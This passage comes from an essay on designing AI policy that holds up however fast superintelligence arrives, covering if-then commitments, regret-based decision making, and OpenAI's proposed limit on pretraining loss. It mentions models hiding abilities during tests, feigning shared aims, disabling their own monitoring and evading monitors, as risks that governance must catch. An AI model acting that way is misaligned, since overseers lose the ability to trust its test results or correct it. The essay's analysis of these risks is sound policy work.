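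Vinge thought prevention would fail even if every government were terrified. He argued that advances bring such a great advantage that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". His argument assumes that whoever gets there first benefits. If leaders came to believe that the winner would die along with everyone else, they would have no advantage to compete for. Persuading them would be hard, because an ordinary gain in AI does bring an advantage, and nobody knows exactly which gain would be the last safe one.

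Prevention has the advantage of operating while governments still have power, can still find the large data centres and still know what they want. Even a partial success, such as a two-year delay, would allow time to improve other policies.

### Waiting for better information

The same doubts could also be a reason to delay planning. If today's models of the world will be useless after the transition, rules that rely on them may be useless too, or harmful if they stay in force. Officials would know much more once they had seen the new systems, and they might even have AI that could help them write better policies.

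This is good advice about details. There is no reason to decide now exactly which test score should make a model need a licence in 2029, and the 10²⁶ threshold shows how quickly such a choice can go wrong. But Vinge's general worries have lasted much better, and people still argue about competition, confinement and surprise in largely the same terms he used in 1993.

But waiting helps only if officials have time to use what they learn, which they wouldn't in a sudden transition. It also leaves the first decisions to the companies, whose own rules would apply by default. If an AI helped write the policies, it might be the same system they were meant to control, so officials would need an independent way to check its advice.

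How long a measure takes to set up is a good guide to whether it can wait. An agency with the legal authority to change a regulatory threshold could do it in an afternoon. Hiring and training people who can inspect a frontier AI laboratory takes a year or more, so a government that hadn't started before the transition would have no inspectors ready.

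## Policy designs meant to hold up at any pace of change

Officials can't know whether they have ten years or ten weeks to prepare for superintelligence, so researchers have looked for ways to make policy that don't depend on the timing. Some propose directions for improvement instead of a full plan. Others write commitments that take effect when a capability appears, look for policies that would work acceptably in many possible futures, or identify the tasks governments can't postpone. Each approach addresses some, but not all, of the five doubts about policies made in advance: time, quantities, visibility, enforcement and aims.

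### Directions instead of a plan

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence will arrive this century and ask how this should change what people want from government. They start from whatever a person already values rather than trying to settle what a good society is.

Bostrom and colleagues ask how the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring should change the weight a person gives to an aim such as economic equality. A socialist and a libertarian start with very different weights, but the new circumstances may move both in the same direction. Bostrom and colleagues call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point. Here, each point is a person's current view and the arrow shows how it should shift. The approach is useful only if many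 of the arrows point the same way.

They sort their aims into four groups. The efficiency group concerns getting the benefits of superintelligence without a disaster. Its aims include quick progress towards safe systems, good safety techniques, and little chaos along the way. Another aim is that somebody be able to take drastic steps if the world would otherwise fail to coordinate and destroy itself, which might include intensive global surveillance or a single authority above all states.

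Allocation covers who gets the benefits. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk of superintelligence, so fairness requires that she share the gains, however quickly they arrive. Great wealth would also make sharing easier to afford. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5% of world output could pay everyone $40,000 a year if the economy were 50 to 75 times larger, which would take about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that rate six doublings would take 210 years. If output doubled every year after AI matched people, as the economist Robin Hanson thinks it might, they would take only six years.

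The population group deals with digital minds. Bostrom and colleagues want to prevent the mistreatment of any that can suffer, and to keep people from creating so many that most live in poverty. They describe splitting a voter's share of the vote among its copies as one way to stop digital voters from gaining influence by copying themselves.

The last group, process, concerns how people make decisions. Decision-makers would need wisdom, technical understanding and a willingness to revise old principles, such as the legal principle that many deals are acceptable because both sides consented. Consent would not protect people from an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything, so the law might recognise it only if the person had a capable AI adviser. Decision-makers would also need either to act very quickly or to slow AI down until ordinary decision-making could keep up.

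This approach deals best with the doubts about aims and quantities, since it fixes no number and protects no particular institution. But its directions can conflict, because an authority strong enough to stabilise the world in an emergency would be a huge concentration of power, which the allocation group is meant to prevent. Bostrom and colleagues don't say how much concentration to accept for the sake of stability. *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's commentary, also objects that nobody can tell what share of the important aims the list covers. The list is probably more useful for rejecting plans than for writing them. For example, a plan that gave nothing to people outside the winning country would fail on allocation at any pace of change.

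### Promises with a trigger

An if-then commitment is a promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability. Holden Karnofsky set out the general case for these commitments in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Their main attraction is that people who disagree about when a danger will arrive, or whether it ever will, can still agree on what to do if it does. A sceptic gives up little by signing, since if the capability never appears, the signer only has to keep testing for it.

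By mid-2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would have one by early 2025. Transformer describes a similar proposal from academics, who wanted governments to plan policy responses to possible conditions, such as a particular capability or harm. California then adopted part of the idea in a 2025 law, which requires large developers to publish frameworks that include the thresholds they use. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. This makes a company's promises partly enforceable, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to make them vaguer.

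A usable trigger has to be detailed. Suppose a developer worries that a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The developer has to choose a safe test that resembles the real task, say who will run it and how often, and decide what score counts as dangerous. It also has to set the trigger somewhat below that score, because safeguards take time to prepare.

The size of that margin depends on the pace of change. If the safeguards take six months and the relevant ability doubles every 4.6 months, the ability will grow about 2.5-fold in the meantime, so the trigger should sit at about 40% of the dangerous level. If progress were ten times as fast, the ability would grow more than 8,000-fold in six months, and a trigger set low enough to allow for that would have gone off years ago. In a sudden transition, the promise works only if the safeguards are ready beforehand or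 the developer can do something immediately, such as stopping.

Karnofsky's formula includes delay. The Carnegie Endowment puts it as "if needed, we'll delay AI deployment". But a company that delays a product can still use the model internally to build the next one, so a promise meant to hold during an intelligence explosion must also cover internal use.

Developers can also miss a trigger altogether. A model may pass from well below the threshold to well above it between two tests, or hide the ability during a test. Sometimes the condition can hardly ever be met, as Tech Trenches says of an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same.

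A trigger can also arrive in a milder form than people imagined, so that nobody feels bound by it. The essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a commitment someone might have written in 2020, to pause if AI showed what looked like deception or pretended to share its developers' aims. AI models have since done both, or come close, and companies have not paused. The example is a little unfair, because its writer chose the triggers knowing what had happened, and much of the deception took place in artificial tests. But it is a good argument for specifying the test as well as the behaviour, since "deception" can mean anything from a false answer in a laboratory game to a model disabling its own monitoring.

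If-then commitments handle time well when the response is prepared in advance, and they handle quantities well when the trigger names a harm directly. They improve visibility only if outsiders can see the test results. Enforcement is also weak, but disclosure in a stock-market prospectus might be an easy way to strengthen it. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic disclosed the delay to its next model in its prospectus a month before its chief executive announced it. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so a company that put its safety triggers in one would have more to lose by ignoring them.

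### Choosing the policy with the least regret

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed robust decision making for planners who can't agree on how likely different futures are. Analysts run each policy through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of assumptions and look for those under which it fails. They then revise the policy to address those failures and test it again. Planners on the Colorado River have used the method because nobody knows how far climate change will reduce the river's flow.

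One way to compare policies is by regret, the gap between a policy's result and the best result any available policy would have achieved in the same future. The scores below are invented and run from 0, the worst possible outcome, to 100, the best.

| Policy | Steady growth | Accelerating growth | Sudden jump | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, and regulate once harms appear | 90 | 50 | 5 | 55 |
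| Prepare inspectors and emergency powers now | 80 | 75 | 45 | 15 |
| Freeze the most capable models now | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 |

Waiting is the best policy for steady growth, which may be the most likely future. But if there is a jump, waiting scores 55 points less than a freeze. Preparing is the best policy only when growth accelerates, yet it never scores more than 15 points below the best available policy, so it is the least-regret choice.

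A government that trusted its own probability estimates could use them instead. If it thought the other two futures equally likely, waiting would have a higher expected score than preparing only if steady growth were more than about 76% likely. On these numbers, a government that was 70% sure of steady growth should still prepare.

An analyst would next ask why preparing scores so poorly in a jump. Perhaps inspectors need a week to get an order to halt a model. Letting them halt one for three days on their own authority might raise the score in a jump from 45 to 55, though false alarms might lower the score under steady growth from 80 to 78. The largest regret would then fall from 15 to 12.

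A weakness of ranking policies by regret is that adding a losing option can change which policy wins. Suppose someone adds a worldwide shutdown of large data centres to the original table, with scores of 10, 20 and 100. Its largest regret is 80, so it loses. But it raises the best available score in a jump to 100, which increases the largest regret from preparing to 55, while the largest regret from a freeze stays at 50. The freeze now wins, although neither policy has changed. Whoever draws up the list of options therefore has a lot of influence over the result.

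The bigger problem is that every score would be somebody's judgment, because AI has nothing comparable to the century of flow records for the Colorado River. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably give preparation a score of zero if AI advanced suddenly, and a freeze would then have the least regret. The method can still show where people disagree, as it does here. It can also cover futures in which fines don't work or companies hide their models, but only if analysts think to add them. Narayanan and Kapoor use similar reasoning to argue for resilience, without scoring the options.

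### What can wait for help from AI

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress within a decade. They calculate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because models at a given level become ten times cheaper to run and companies have 2.5 times as many chips to run them on. If those trends last until AI research effort equals human effort, AI will determine the pace of research from then on. They expect a smaller speed-up where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development.

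If events sped up, people would not speed up with them. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

A natural reply is that superintelligence could deal with all of this for us. If it is hostile, other preparations are pointless, and if it is on our side, it will do the work better. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, there is limited value in spending more today on searching for drugs by hand. They would leave a problem until later unless at least one of these is true:

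- it will arrive before AI is able to help with it
- a chance to deal with it will close before then
- work done now would bring AI's help sooner, or change who gets it and what kind of advice it gives

A seizure of power may happen early. A small group could use moderately capable AI to take over a country or a company, and a more capable system built later would then belong to that group.

The United States and China might agree to share power while neither knows which of them will have the stronger AI. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the future's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to share. This is a good argument for negotiating early, although the winner could still break the agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that countries might eventually build automated armies that verifiably obey a treaty, but these would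 help only if the technology were available before one country had won.

Helping governments use AI sooner is a much more mundane measure. American and British civil servants who do sensitive work can't easily use the best publicly available AI models. Changing the procurement rules and training staff would be cheap now but very hard in the middle of a crisis.

By the same test, nanotechnology and technology for altering people's preferences can mostly wait, though MacAskill and Moorhouse want at least a few people to become experts.

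The test answers the doubt about time better than any of the other designs. But it assumes that later help from AI will be trustworthy, so a government that can't check its AI adviser's honesty should move more problems onto the early list. Acting early can also lock in a mistake. MacAskill and Moorhouse want work on the rights of digital minds to start now, but they also think people could make serious mistakes in several directions, so the first laws should probably be easy to repeal.

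They also suggest agreeing beforehand on what would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing 50% of machine-learning researchers' work. That threshold is hard to measure. For example, OpenAI's figures on its own agents are success rates on particular kinds of task, not a share of all the work researchers do.

### A limit on how well models predict text

These designs can help to judge a policy that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed at the end of November 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to pass each one. Altman and Brockman prefer to measure progress mainly by perplexity, an idea Jakub Pachocki had set out the week before in OpenAI's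 *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss. If a model gave probability p to the token (a word or part of one) that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss. GPT-3.5 had an average loss of about 0.99, equivalent to giving the right token a typical probability of 37%. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, or roughly 50%, but doesn't know what they will be.

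The proposal is an if-then commitment in which loss is the trigger and better monitoring is the condition for continuing. But OpenAI gives no number for the limit, doesn't define the monitoring milestone precisely, and doesn't say who would judge it or what would happen to a company that went ahead. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes Altman as calling the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

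The proposal has two strengths in a sudden transition. A company would have to stop at the limit whether it got there in a week or in five years. Loss would also reflect improvements in training methods, which a compute threshold would miss. Pachocki thinks AI could rapidly produce many such improvements as soon as 2027, and doubts that monitoring would advance as quickly.

The main weakness, and one of Kaplan's objections, is that loss does not measure progress made after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's chart, although nearly three years separate them. A limit just below that level would have allowed all the development of reasoning models.

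Pachocki acknowledges this problem and adds others. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows how low the loss can go. Near that floor, a tiny improvement might bring a large leap in ability, so the same drop in loss wouldn't always add the same amount of danger. Companies also measure loss on different text. OpenAI measured its published figures on internal code that its rivals don't have. An outside tester could run every company's models on the same secret text, but would have to measure loss per character, because models divide text into tokens differently.

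Perplexity is also a poor measure for the stated aim of limiting AI relative to people. Language models were already better than people at predicting the next token when they were still poor at most other things, so no particular perplexity corresponds to human ability.

Kaplan and OpenAI both want to avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight, but they disagree, mostly over what to measure. According to IT之家, Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors working inside the companies, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

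Kaplan also reports that Anthropic's larger models do better on automated tests for misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If larger models really behave better, a limit on pretraining could leave companies relying on worse-behaved ones. These scores are weak evidence, though, because more capable models are also better at recognising that they are being tested.

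Kaplan's combination of measures is the better choice under robust decision making, because a limit on loss alone works if progress comes from pretraining but not if it comes from reinforcement learning, and nobody knows which will matter more next year. Companies could agree to stop when any one of several measures crossed its limit. If each of four measures had a 30% chance of missing a dangerous model, and the misses were independent, all four would miss it less than 1% of the time. Using more measures would also cause more false alarms. If each measure wrongly stopped a safe model 10% of the time, again independently, at least one would do so 34% of the time. Companies would dislike that and might press for looser limits.

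MacAskill and Moorhouse's test suggests that some parts can't wait. Auditors need access before a model approaches the limit, and developers need better monitoring before they can meet the condition for exceeding it. The agreement itself should also come early, since a company with a clear lead would have more to lose by stopping. OpenAI says its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

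Under the vector field approach, the companies would choose a level of risk for everyone, including people who will never use their products. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they don't propose a way to make that decision. A legislature could set the limits and punish violations. It could also protect the companies from competition law, which might otherwise forbid rivals to agree to hold back their products.

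### Which recommendations need gradual change

The panels rarely said how quickly AI could change before their advice stopped working. The table sorts their main recommendations by whether each would still be useful if a transition took only a few weeks. "Partly" means a measure would help if the government had set it up beforehand.

| Recommendation | Needs gradual change? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
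| Let only people authorise nuclear weapons (NSCAI) | Hardly | A government can adopt it at once, and it doesn't depend on what AI can do |
| Protect whistleblowers (California working group) | Hardly | Employees may notice a jump first and could report it the same day |
| Study defences against AI-driven attacks (AAAI, 2009) | Partly | Better security helps against sudden attacks, but takes years to install |
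| Hire technical experts (AI100, 2016) | Partly | Hiring is slow, but experts already in post could advise immediately |
| Require outside evaluation and incident reports (California working group) | Partly | Evaluators need access beforehand, and somebody must be able to act on their findings |
| Rent out advanced chips instead of selling them (USCC, 2025) | Partly | Providers could cut off a customer at once, but officials would update the rules slowly |
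| Fund an AGI programme through multi-year contracts (USCC, 2024) | Largely | The contracts need years, and the plan doesn't cover control of the result |
| Leave rules to each industry's regulator (AI100, 2016) | Largely | Many regulators would have to respond separately to the same model |
| Track competitiveness with a scorecard (Atlantic Council) | Largely | It would record a jump only after it happened |
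| Hold regular scientific reviews and talks (UN Advisory Body) | Largely | A whole transition could fit between two meetings |
| Agree on a treaty now and detailed duties later (UN-linked panel on AGI) | Largely | The duties that matter most would come last |

The measures that hardly depend on gradual change are narrow and would leave most of the danger untouched. The treaty has the widest reach, but it would be among the slowest to take effect. Its drafters could reduce the delay by negotiating the first detailed duties together with the general text, including what states must do if a tripwire goes off. States can also apply a treaty provisionally, before they have all ratified it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade governed much of world trade on that basis from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.
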